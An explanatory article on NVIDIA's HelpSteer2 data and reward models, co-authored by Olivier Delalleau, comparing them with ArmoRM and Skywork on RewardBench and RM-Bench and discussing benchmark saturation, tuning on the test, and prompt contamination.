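# The NVIDIA reward models co-authored by Olivier Delalleau: their reception and the RewardBench debate

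## What did the NVIDIA team release, and what did first place on RewardBench measure?

A reward model is a language model that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a score, which developers use as a stand-in for human judgement. Between June and October 2024, a team at the chip company NVIDIA released HelpSteer2, a small dataset of human ratings, then an extension called HelpSteer2-Preference, and three reward models trained on this data. Two of the three took first place on RewardBench, a benchmark and public leaderboard run by the Allen Institute for AI. Zhilin Wang was first author of both papers, and Olivier Delalleau was a co-author. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes the ratings and the first two models. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) adds the preference data and the third model.

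### What reward models are for

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns one from people's choices. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced RewardBench, describes the usual method. People see a prompt with two responses and pick the better one. Developers copy a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train this copy, the reward model, to predict those choices. A second language model, the policy, then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty usually keeps the policy from drifting too far from its starting point.

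PPO and REINFORCE are two such algorithms. Both compare a response's score with the policy's expected score on that prompt. PPO trains an extra network, the critic, to predict the expected score. The NVIDIA team's version of REINFORCE samples four responses to each prompt and compares each one's score with those of the other three. DPO trains directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, using the starting model's probabilities as the reference point.

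A reward model is also useful when no policy is being trained. In best-of-N sampling, a language model generates N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The team used a similar method to build HelpSteer2. To fill in the assistant's earlier turns in multi-turn conversations, it sampled 16 candidates per turn and kept the one with the best average rank under two reward models and a language model. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes a larger use. Over 98% of the data in that model's alignment training was synthetic, and the company used its reward model to discard weak dialogues and rank pairs of responses.

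### Two ways to train one

A regression reward model learns to predict a rating. HelpSteer2's annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The model's added layer outputs five numbers, one per attribute, and training minimises the squared error:

loss = average of (predicted rating − human rating)²

If annotators gave a response 3 for helpfulness, the model's squared error on that attribute is 1 if it predicts 2 and 4 if it predicts 1. The team combined the five attribute scores into one with a weighted sum. To align policies with its 70-billion-parameter model, it used 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence. It chose these weights because they best separated good from bad responses on RewardBench's prompts.

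A Bradley-Terry reward model sees no ratings, only pairs. It assumes that the probability of people preferring one response to another depends on the difference between the two scores, passed through the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a probability. Training then minimises

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss is about 0.05 if the model scores the preferred response 3 points higher than the other response, and about 3.05 if it scores the preferred response 3 points lower.

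This loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes nothing, and the absolute score has no meaning. The third NVIDIA model's scores for RewardBench responses ranged from −33.5 to about 2.7. Its model card, NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B Reward*, says that scores are comparable only between responses to the same prompt. A regression score of 4, by contrast, means roughly what a human rating of 4 means, which is useful for filtering data with a fixed threshold.

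Wang, Dong and colleagues claimed that regression has another advantage. Longer responses tend to be more helpful, so a model trained only on preferences can learn to reward length itself, while a model with a separate verbosity output can distinguish length from helpfulness. That is plausible, but any reduction in length bias may owe more to the HelpSteer2 data than to the method, because the correlation between verbosity and helpfulness was only 0.06, down from 0.26 in the team's earlier HelpSteer dataset.

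### The data and its licence

HelpSteer2 contains 10,681 prompts with two responses each. More than 95% of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where ChatGPT users share their conversations, and the team kept only what the users had typed. It removed non-English prompts and prompts with code, because the annotators were English speakers in the United States without programming expertise. NVIDIA's own models wrote about 86% of the responses. The rest came from Mixtral, an open model by the French company Mistral, and from human writers at the data vendor Scale AI.

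About 1,000 annotators worked on the ratings. At least three rated each response, and two more joined if the first three differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness. The team then kept the three ratings that agreed most. The team's conference slides include an example of why: ratings of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4 average 0.8, even though four of the five people thought the response worthless, while the three closest ratings average 0. If even the closest three differed by more than 2 points, the team dropped the prompt. The final dataset excludes about half of all annotations.

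The team tracked agreement with a weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly, and which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. For helpfulness it began at 0.465. Clearer guidelines, the selection of the three closest ratings and the removal of unreliable annotators raised it to 0.706, and dropping the disputed prompts raised it to 0.791. Some of this rise reflects better annotation, but some is arithmetic, because removing ratings that disagree raises agreement among the rest. The discarded ratings may not all have been mistakes. In *Diverging Preferences*, which Delalleau also co-authored, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that most disagreements between annotators stem from causes such as underspecified tasks and differing tastes in style, and that it is wrong to treat them as simple noise. Still,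 the filtering did seem to help training. In the later paper, when the team put back the preference pairs it had dropped for wide disagreement, the resulting model scored a full point lower on RewardBench.

HelpSteer2 carries a CC-BY-4.0 licence, which permits commercial use with attribution. This mattered because the stronger open preference datasets of the time, such as UltraFeedback and Nectar, relied on GPT-4 to judge the responses. Providers' terms of use forbid customers to develop competing models with the outputs, so a company that trained its own model on such data took a legal risk that a university lab could mostly ignore. Datasets without that problem existed, but they were weaker. The team trained the same Llama 3 70B base model on four permissively licensed datasets and tested each result on RewardBench:

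| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8 |
| Open Assistant | 79.1 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | 73.9 |
| HelpSteer | 66.1 |

Because the base model was held fixed, the gap of nearly ten points over the next-best dataset is good evidence that HelpSteer2 is better data, at least as RewardBench measures it. Others adopted it quickly, and according to the slides, all of the top ten models on the leaderboard on 8 November 2024 had used it.

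### How RewardBench keeps score

RewardBench consists of 2,985 prompts, each with a response that its makers verified as the better one and a response they verified as worse. The reward model scores the two separately. If the better response gets the higher score, the model wins the pair; guessing would win half. The pairs fall into four categories:

- Chat (358 pairs) mostly sets a strong model's answer against a much weaker one.
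- Chat-Hard (456) has pairs that are difficult to tell apart, including fluent responses that answer a subtly different question.
- Safety (740) tests whether the model prefers a refusal to a dangerous request, and also whether it prefers an answer when a harmless request merely sounds dangerous.
- Reasoning (1,431) pairs correct code with buggy code and correct mathematics with flawed solutions, weighted so that code and mathematics count equally.

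The score that NVIDIA reports is the plain average of the four category accuracies. For Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, the model that came first in June 2024, the sum is

(95.8 + 87.1 + 91.5 + 93.7) / 4 = 92.0

The categories count equally toward the final score but differ in size, so individual pairs carry different weights. One Chat pair is worth about 0.07 points and the average Reasoning pair under 0.02, so a model can gain as much from one extra win in Chat as from four in Reasoning.

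A fifth section, Prior Sets, used test data from older preference datasets. Lambert and colleagues gave it half weight in their overall score, citing noise and a lack of clearly defined tasks. The NVIDIA team reported it separately, and its models did poorly there, with the 340B model scoring 67.4. The team explained that competitors had probably trained on the matching training data. Including the section at half weight would lower the 340B model's overall score from 92.0 to 89.3.

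First place meant that a model put the pairs in the verified order more often, averaged over four categories, than any other model listed on that date. The leaderboard listed over 80 models in June and over 140 in October. Within a pair, a win by a hundredth of a point counts the same as a win by ten. The test also doesn't involve training a policy against the reward model, which is one reason researchers later raised doubts about high scores.

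### The three models

| | Llama3-70B-SteerLM-RM | Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama 3 70B (Meta) | Nemotron-4 340B (NVIDIA) | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct (Meta) |
| Method | Regression | Regression | Regression, then Bradley-Terry |
| Chat | 91.3 | 95.8 | 97.5 |
| Chat-Hard | 80.3 | 87.1 | 85.7 |
| Safety | 92.8 | 91.5 | 95.1 |
| Reasoning | 90.7 | 93.7 | 98.1 |
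| Overall | 88.8 | 92.0 | 94.1 |
| First place | no | June 2024 | October 2024 |

The first two models share their data and method, so the 3.2-point difference between them comes from the starting model. The June result therefore reflected the strength of NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter base model as much as that of HelpSteer2.

The third model is a fifth of that size and scores higher. It came out of an attempt to determine whether regression or Bradley-Terry training works better. Earlier comparisons were unfair because the ratings and preferences came from different datasets. While rating HelpSteer2, however, the annotators had also said which of the two responses they preferred, whether it was slightly better, better or much better, and why. They could not declare a tie. The team had held this preference data back because it lacked the resources to test it. After similar filtering, 7,118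 pairs remained. The preferences contained information that the ratings lacked, since annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

To use the strength of a preference, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues introduced a scaled Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −m × log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Here m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", so training on a "much better" pair has the same effect as including it three times. An older variant, from Meta's Llama 2, puts m inside the function, as −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m), which pushes the model to score the chosen response at least m points above the rejected one. Suppose annotators called a response much better and the model scores it 1 point higher than the other. The order is right, but the older loss is 2.13, compared with 0.94 for the scaled loss. If the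 model instead scores it 3 points lower, the scaled loss is larger, at 9.15 compared with 6.00.

On the matched data, the best regression model scored 93.0 and the scaled Bradley-Terry model 92.7. The team concluded that the choice of method matters little as long as the loss uses everything the annotators recorded, which somewhat weakens its earlier case for regression. The team reached 93.7 by combining the two methods, first training a regression model on helpfulness alone and then continuing from those weights with the scaled loss. The gain seems to come from the new preference labels, because the same second stage scored only 92.9 with pairs derived from the old ratings.

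The last step, ExPO, involves no training at all. It takes the weights before and after the Bradley-Terry stage and moves further along the line from the first to the second:

new weights = regression weights + 1.52 × (Bradley-Terry weights − regression weights)

A factor of 1 would return the Bradley-Terry model unchanged, so 1.52 goes about 50% past it. The team chose 1.52 by trying factors from 1.1 to 2.0, then searching more finely around the best one. The overall score rose from 93.7 to 94.1 because Safety and Reasoning improved, while Chat fell slightly and Chat-Hard did not change.

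The team reported the saved version of each model that scored highest on RewardBench, so the benchmark served partly as a tuning target as well as a test. This probably inflated the result a little, which matters because the next model on the list, from the company Skywork, was only 0.4 points behind at 93.8.

NVIDIA's announcement stressed that the reward model was trained only on CC-BY-4.0 data. This is true only of the reward training, which started from a Meta model. The release carries Meta's Llama 3.1 licence.

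### Delalleau's part

Delalleau is third of nine authors on the HelpSteer2 paper and third of eight on HelpSteer2-Preference. He also co-authored the team's training software, which *NeMo-Aligner* describes (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024). He is again third author on *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which presents a successor dataset of over 40,000 samples.

Delalleau has made no known public comment on the three reward models. His Hugging Face profile shows that he "liked" the RewardBench leaderboard in 2024, without a remark, and NVIDIA's author page lists the company's blog post about the October model under Wang's name. In the papers, Delalleau and his co-authors argued jointly for regression, permissive licences and the combined method, and nothing on record shows where his own view might differ.

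## How did the NVIDIA models compare with ArmoRM, Skywork and other open reward models?

Two NVIDIA models took first place on RewardBench, both by narrow leads that came from different categories. In June 2024, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward beat ArmoRM, a model less than a fortieth of its size, by 92.0 to 90.8, and only because it did much better on Chat-Hard. In October, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward beat Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B by 94.1 to 93.8, although it scored nearly six points lower on Chat-Hard. Both leads are less than a point on RM-Bench, a test that varies the style of a response separately from its correctness.

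### ArmoRM

Most reward models output a single number, which doesn't show why a response scored well. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) aimed for a score that people could break down into its components. For instance, if 60% of a response's score came from its length, a developer could see the problem and correct it.

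ArmoRM starts from an existing 8-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry reward model, whose weights stay frozen. A layer on top predicts 19 ratings, including helpfulness, honesty, safety and code readability. This layer was trained on about 585,000 rated examples from eight datasets. No example has all 19 ratings, so the training loss skips the missing ones. Five of the ratings are the attributes of HelpSteer, NVIDIA's first dataset, which Delalleau also co-authored. Another five are GPT-4's ratings from UltraFeedback.

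A small second network decides how much each rating counts. It reads only the prompt and outputs 19 weights, none negative, that add up to 1. The final score is

score = sum over all 19 ratings of weight(prompt) × (rating − λ × verbosity rating)

ArmoRM can give safety most of the weight when a prompt asks for help with a weapon, and almost none when the prompt is a maths problem. NVIDIA's 2024 regression models use the same weights for every prompt. Most of ArmoRM's ratings rise with verbosity, so it corrects for length by subtracting λ times the verbosity rating from each one. Its developers chose each λ to bring that rating's correlation with verbosity down to zero on a reference dataset. The verbosity rating is HelpSteer's, so the correction depends on the work of NVIDIA's annotators.

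ArmoRM averaged 90.8 over RewardBench's four main categories, compared with 84.7 for the frozen model it was built on. The gain of about six points came from adding a new output layer and a small weighting network. Some of it may come from training on material similar to the benchmark's. The reasoning score rose from 86.4 to 97.3, and the weighting network's training data included 80,000 maths pairs from the same source as RewardBench's maths pairs.

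### Skywork-Reward

The company Skywork AI concentrated on selecting data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, started from a pool of 378,000 public preference pairs and kept about 82,000:

| Source | Pairs kept | Who chose the better response |
|---|---|---|
| Magpie | 59,539 | ArmoRM |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | People |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | People |

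Magpie is a family of datasets in which Meta's Llama models write both the prompts and the responses. The team ranked its pairs by the average ArmoRM score of the two responses, then kept the top 30% in maths and in code and the top 10% of everything else. It had to adjust the ranking by hand, because ArmoRM often rated an 8B model's responses above those of 70B models. From WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, the team kept only adversarial pairs that an earlier version of its reward model already ranked correctly. Adding the rest had reduced general accuracy more than it improved safety.

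Training used the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, after seven alternatives did no better. Selecting the data did help. Google's Gemma 2 27B scored 88.1 on RewardBench after training on an older mixture of 700,000 pairs, 92.6 after training on the full pool, and 93.8 after training on the selection.

ArmoRM labelled 73% of the preference pairs selected to train Skywork's models, and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset supplied another 9%. By the end of October, Skywork had removed pairs whose prompts overlapped with RewardBench and retrained its 27B model, which scored 94.3 on the benchmark, ahead of NVIDIA's 70B model.

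### Where the leads came from

| NVIDIA's margin in | 340B model over ArmoRM | 70B model over Skywork 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | −1.1 | +1.7 |
| Chat-Hard | +10.3 | −5.7 |
| Safety | −0.7 | +3.2 |
| Reasoning | −3.6 | +2.0 |
| Overall | +1.2 | +0.3 |

Chat-Hard raised the 340B model's average by about 2.6 points relative to ArmoRM's, while the other three categories combined reduced that lead by about 1.4. Including Prior Sets at half weight narrows the lead further, to 89.3 against 89.0. NVIDIA's suspicion about its competitors' training data was right in ArmoRM's case, since ArmoRM's weighting network was trained partly on HH-RLHF and SHP, two of the datasets from which Prior Sets was drawn.

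In the June paper, Wang, Dong and colleagues called Chat-Hard probably the most relevant category, arguing that developers usually start with a good model and need to tell its good answers from its excellent ones. By that standard, the October result was a step back. The new model scored 85.7 on Chat-Hard, lower than Skywork and lower than NVIDIA's own 340B model, which scored 87.1.

### Did GPT-4's labels cost NVIDIA Chat-Hard?

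One possible explanation, according to Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, is that Skywork's model was simply better at predicting GPT-4's labels. Chat-Hard draws on two older benchmarks, LLMBar and MT-Bench, and by their account people chose the correct answers in three of its six subsets and GPT-4 chose them in the other three. Skywork had trained on OffsetBias, which GPT-4 labelled. The team added that the creators of both older benchmarks had noticed a tendency to favour models trained on GPT-4 data.

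| Subset | Pairs | NVIDIA 70B | Skywork 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Set by people* | | | |
| LLMBar manual | 46 | 76.1 | 78.3 |
| LLMBar neighbor | 134 | 88.8 | 89.6 |
| LLMBar natural | 100 | 95.0 | 96.0 |
| *Set by GPT-4, according to NVIDIA* | | | |
| LLMBar GPTInst | 92 | 87.0 | 97.8 |
| LLMBar GPTOut | 47 | 72.3 | 91.5 |
| MT-Bench hard | 37 | 75.7 | 86.5 |

The models' scores differ by at most 2.2 points on the first three subsets and by 10.8 to 19.2 points on the others. Skywork's model judged 26 more pairs correctly than NVIDIA's, 23 of them in the GPT-4 subsets. The results split as the team describes, but there are three reasons to doubt its explanation.

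GPT-4 seems to have played a different role in GPTInst and GPTOut. According to Lambert and colleagues, it wrote the misleading text in these subsets, either a similar prompt or an unhelpful response. They also say that people verified the chosen and rejected responses throughout RewardBench. If so, a reward model can score highly there without matching GPT-4's preferences.

ArmoRM's results also show that training on many GPT-4 ratings is not enough to produce Skywork's scores on the LLMBar subsets GPTInst and GPTOut. ArmoRM trained on far more of these ratings than Skywork's model did, yet it scored only 77.2 on GPTInst and 66.0 on GPTOut, below NVIDIA's model on both. It did match Skywork's 86.5 on MT-Bench hard, where the correct answer does depend on a judge's ratings. ArmoRM is much smaller than NVIDIA's model, so the comparison between them is imperfect.

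Unlike other GPT-4-labelled data, OffsetBias has rejected responses that look well-formed but contain specific errors, which is close to what LLMBar's adversarial subsets test. Training to detect such errors would explain Skywork's advantage at least as well as preferences learned from GPT-4 would. NVIDIA's explanation is most convincing for MT-Bench hard, which contributed four of the 26 pairs. Even if it holds for all three subsets, NVIDIA's model would only be roughly level with Skywork's, which got one more pair right in each of the human-labelled subsets.

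### RM-Bench: style against substance

In many RewardBench pairs, a strong model wrote the better response and a weak model the worse one, so a reward model can score well by recognising the strong model's style. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) tried to remove that shortcut with *RM-Bench*, a benchmark of over 1,300 prompts in chat, safety, maths and code. For most prompts, GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the incorrect response, and the two may differ by a single word. In one example, the correct response says Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the incorrect one says it illustrates quantum entanglement. An 8B reward model gave them 4.48 and 4.47, but gave a longer version of the incorrect response 4.66.

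GPT-4o also wrote every response in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing each correct version with each incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The correct response is more elaborate than the incorrect one in the three "easy" comparisons, matches its style in the three "normal" ones, and is less elaborate in the three "hard" ones. A model that scored responses only on correctness would do equally well at all three levels.

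| | RewardBench | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM 8B | 90.8 | 80.4 | 71.5 | 55.8 | 69.2 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 92.0 | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.5 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8 | 89.6 | 75.4 | 50.0 | 70.5 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 94.1 | 92.2 | 76.8 | 48.0 | 70.7 |

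ArmoRM's figures come from *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which reprints them from a table by the Skywork team. The last two rows come from NVIDIA's own tests, and their overall figures average the four subject areas. Averaging the three difficulty levels instead would give 71.7 and 72.3.

The RewardBench score rises by 3.3 points from the top of the table to the bottom. The score on easy pairs rises by almost 12 points, while the score on hard pairs falls by almost 8. Guessing would score 50 on the hard pairs, so NVIDIA's best model did slightly worse than chance when the wrong answer was longer or better formatted. In this group, a higher RewardBench score went with a stronger preference for elaborate style, though five models are too few to establish a rule.

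The drop from 56.1 to 48.0 between NVIDIA's two models fits the team's early argument for a separate verbosity output. Only the 340B model has one, but the two models also differ in base model and loss function. Even the 340B model separates length from correctness only to a limited extent. When Liu, Yao and colleagues plotted its correctness scores against its verbosity scores, right and wrong answers were clearly separated only in safety, and overlapped heavily in maths and code.

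Models with similar totals also had different strengths. The 340B model scored 52.1 on hard chat pairs, against 33.9 for Skywork's 8B model, and led by 15 to 18 points on hard maths and code. Skywork's model did much better on harmless requests that sounded dangerous, scoring 89.6 against 65.8 on hard pairs. This is probably because the Skywork team used WildGuardMix to build pairs that rank an answer above a refusal whenever the prompt is benign.

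### What does a 340B model offer over an 8B one?

Scoring a response takes about as much computation as generating one token, so the computation needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. The 340B model needs about 42 times as much computation as an 8B model and, at two bytes per parameter, about 680 gigabytes of memory instead of 16.

In June 2024 NVIDIA's 340B model scored ten points higher than ArmoRM on Chat-Hard, but on RM-Bench the two were within 0.6 points of each other at every difficulty level. By October Skywork's 8B model had caught up on Chat-Hard, with 87.3 against 87.1. The 340B model did show that a strong base needs little data. It was trained on about 10,000 prompts with human ratings, while ArmoRM used over half a million rated examples and nearly a million preference pairs, many of them rated by GPT-4. That was a real benefit for a company that wanted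 to avoid GPT-4's output. But NVIDIA's team soon found that Llama 3.1 70B Instruct was a better starting point, which left little reason to run the larger model.

### Newer data, smaller models

HelpSteer3-Preference appeared in March 2025 and is more than four times the size of its predecessor. It adds science, programming and 13 languages other than English. Over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries or regions worked on it, and they needed relevant degrees to judge science questions and experience as software engineers to judge code. Wang, Zeng and colleagues also ran the fairest available comparison of the rival datasets by training the same model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, on each. They tested the resulting models on RM-Bench and on JudgeBench, where a model must pick the correct one of two answers to difficult questions in knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding.

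| Training data | RM-Bench | RM-Bench hard | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, multilingual part | 82.4 | 80.0 | 69.4 |
| HelpSteer3, English parts | 79.9 | 71.1 | 73.7 |
| HelpSteer3, everything | 78.5 | 71.9 | 68.9 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3 | 64.5 | 68.6 |
| INF-ORM | 76.3 | 64.5 | 66.9 |
| Skywork | 73.6 | 63.3 | 64.9 |

Training on HelpSteer2-Preference gave scores 3.7 points higher on both RM-Bench and JudgeBench than training on Skywork's much larger selection of data. That is better evidence for the quality of NVIDIA's data than the 0.3-point lead on RewardBench, though NVIDIA ran the test itself. HelpSteer3's headline results, 82.4 on RM-Bench and 73.7 on JudgeBench, somewhat overstate its advantage because they come from two models trained on different parts of the data. Training on all of the HelpSteer3 data improved on HelpSteer2-Preference by 1.2 points on RM-Bench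 and 0.3 on JudgeBench.

The model trained on the multilingual part of the data did best on an English benchmark because answer length affected its scores less. When the wrong answer was detailed instead of concise, the English-trained model scored a concise correct answer above it 24.8 points less often, compared with 6.4 points for the multilingual model.

Skywork scaled up its data instead of its parameters. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million preference pairs and trained eight models, of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 26 million of them. People first labelled a small set of pairs under strict rules, using search engines and other tools to check facts and code. The team then tested a reward model, trained on the data so far, on those human-labelled pairs. For each pair it got wrong, they fetched up to eight similar ones from the unlabelled pool,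 and for each pair it got right with high confidence, only about one. Language models labelled the new pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs. In a second stage, the team used the best reward model and another trained only on human-verified data to filter tens of millions more pairs automatically.

The paper compares the models on seven benchmarks, including RewardBench and RM-Bench:

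| Model | RewardBench | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM 8B | 90.4 | 67.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, retrained | 94.3 | 71.2 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 93.9 | 71.6 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 73.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6B | 85.2 | 70.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 1.7B | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B (Qwen3) | 93.7 | 79.3 |

NVIDIA's 70B model still outscored ArmoRM and the first Skywork series. But a new 1.7B model beat the NVIDIA model by 3.6 points on average, despite a lower RewardBench score. The strongest of the new 8B models scored 96.0 on RM-Bench and 93.5 on its hard pairs. Other researchers have since tested whether those scores reflect overfitting.

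Results in *Patterning in Practice* also suggest that sensitivity to style comes more from the data than from model size. A 9B version of Gemma 2, trained on Skywork's first data selection with overlapping prompts removed, scored 42.4 on RM-Bench's hard pairs, compared with 42.1 for Skywork's own 27B version.

### Who reused HelpSteer2

Much of HelpSteer2's influence came through Skywork, whose training data included HelpSteer2's pairs. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), INF-ORM's developers took Skywork's pairs and had GPT-4o grade how much better each chosen response was. The training of their 70B model, which overtook NVIDIA's on RewardBench, gave more weight to clear preferences, as NVIDIA's scaled loss does. The same Skywork pairs were the seed for Skywork-Reward-V2's 40 million pairs. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that by 2025, 16 of the top 20 models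 on RewardBench shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had been trained on very similar data. They took this as a sign that open reward models had stagnated since September 2024.

*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) describes an experiment that used only the prompts from HelpSteer2. A 1B Llama model wrote two responses to each prompt, and ArmoRM, rather than any NVIDIA model, supplied the preferences.

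## Why did researchers stop trusting high RewardBench scores?

Nathan Lambert, RewardBench's lead author, and Zhilin Wang, first author of the HelpSteer2 papers, were among those who came to doubt high scores on the benchmark. By late 2024, the leading models differed by less than the test could measure. Developers had used it to choose between versions of their own models, and some of its prompts had turned up in training data. The top models may still have been good, but a score of 95 was weak evidence that a model was better than one that scored 94.

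### Saturation

When RewardBench came out in March 2024, most of the top models scored between 60% and 70%. By mid-year the best had passed 90%, and Lambert wrote in his newsletter, Interconnects, that a second version was "already needed". He conceded that the dataset had bugs and that it was unclear how well scores predicted the results of RLHF, although better models tended to rank higher on the leaderboard.

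By December the best score was over 95%. Wang (2025), in *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025*, argued that further optimisation was probably counterproductive because only about 95% of the benchmark's labels are correct. That figure was his personal judgement, and he had not audited the labels. If he is right, a perfect judge would score about 95%. A model that scores 97.8%, as Skywork's best later did, disagrees with only 2.2% of the labels, so it must agree with more than half of the wrong ones.

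A model can also pick the correct solution in RewardBench's maths pairs without checking the maths. Wang cited a finding from another benchmark, ReWordBench, that the correct and incorrect solutions in those pairs mark their final answers in different formats.

Even with perfect labels, 2,985 pairs are too few to separate models this close together. If the pairs in a category are a random sample of possible pairs, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n the number of pairs. For NVIDIA's 70B model this gives:

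| | Score | Pairs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.5 | 358 | 0.8 |
| Chat-Hard | 85.7 | 456 | 1.6 |
| Safety | 95.1 | 740 | 0.8 |
| Reasoning | 98.1 | 1,431 | 0.4 |
| Overall | 94.1 | 2,985 | 0.5 |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall score runs from about 93.1 to 95.1. The true margin of error is probably somewhat larger, because the code pairs repeat the same problems in six programming languages.

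In October 2024, NVIDIA led Skywork by 0.3 points, equivalent to four or five Chat pairs. That lead was smaller than one standard error of the difference between their scores. The standard error would be 0.7 points if the scores were independent. It is lower because both models judged the same pairs and got most of the same ones right. But their category scores differed by up to 5.7 points, so they must have disagreed on enough pairs to keep the standard error at about 0.4 points or more.

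Liu and colleagues at Skywork found a similar problem when they compared 31 leading open models on several benchmarks for their V2 paper. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to over 90, scores on the newer benchmarks sometimes rose, fell or stayed the same.

### Tuning on the test

In October 2024 the NVIDIA team called RewardBench "trusted" and argued that its 23 subcategories made overfitting to particular tasks less likely. The variety is a reasonable defence against a model that specialises in one kind of question. It doesn't help when developers use the overall score to choose between versions of a model, because the winning version may have scored higher by chance across many subcategories.

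A RewardBench score published in HelpSteer2-Preference could be the highest of twelve. According to the paper's appendices, Wang and colleagues tried three learning rates for each type of reward model and saved a checkpoint every ten training steps. They ran four checkpoints per learning rate on RewardBench, the three with the lowest validation loss and the last one, and reported the best result overall. If all twelve versions were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, the best score would still be about 0.3 points above the average, as much as NVIDIA's whole lead.

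The search was far larger for the regression model with five outputs. To combine the outputs into one score, the team tested about four million combinations of weights on RewardBench, trying every value from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1 for each output. Many of these combinations are equivalent, since only the ratios between weights affect the ranking. Even after this tuning, the model scored 92.4, below the 93.0 of a model that predicted only helpfulness and had no weights to tune.

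The team tried 28 factors for ExPO, the final step that extrapolates the model's weights, but the paper doesn't state which data the team used to compare them. It was probably RewardBench, given the rest of the procedure, though the team also had 352 validation pairs. The choice of data matters because NVIDIA would have been second to Skywork without the 0.4 points from ExPO.

Liu and colleagues at Skywork also compared loss functions on the benchmark, and the one they used beat the runner-up by only 0.1 points. After releasing their first models, they filtered the training data further and reached 96.8 with a 27B model and 95.5 with an 8B one. They held these models back to test them in RLHF first, and wrote that it was unclear whether the scores reflected overfitting or a better reward signal.

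### Overlapping prompts

Around October 2024, Lambert searched Skywork's training data for sequences of 7 to 13 words that also appeared in RewardBench's prompts. Lambert, posting as natolambert, in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, listed the matches by subset. They add up to 673:

| Part of RewardBench | Matches | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 233 | 447 |
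| Code | 297 | 984 |
| Safety | 65 | 740 |
| Chat-Hard | 41 | 456 |
| Chat | 37 | 358 |

His script searched six parts of Skywork's data separately and could count the same RewardBench prompt once in each part, so the number of distinct prompts may be lower than his count.

The overlap seems to have been an accident. Lambert traced it to Magpie Ultra, the Magpie dataset generated by Llama 3.1 405B. The model produced the users' messages from an empty chat template, so nobody would expect them to include test prompts. Lambert thought Meta had probably trained Llama on some of the same prompts, which the model then reproduced. He published a cleaned dataset and added a flag to the leaderboard for models known to have used the original.

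Skywork removed the matching Magpie Ultra pairs, released the rest as version 0.2 and retrained its models. The 8B model's score rose from 92.5 to 93.1 and the 27B model's from 93.8 to 94.3. Liu and colleagues pointed out that real contamination should have inflated the original scores, so removing it should have lowered them. They suggested that many of the deleted pairs contained preferences that conflicted with those in RewardBench.

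Version 0.2 still had some matches, mostly scattered across other sources, but removing those as well left the scores virtually unchanged. Other popular datasets had the same problem, according to Skywork's run of Lambert's script and NVIDIA's own account:

| Training data | RewardBench prompts matched | Training prompts matched |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Skywork, version 0.1 | 673 | 5,402 |
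| Skywork, version 0.2 | 460 | 445 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | about 42 | 42 |

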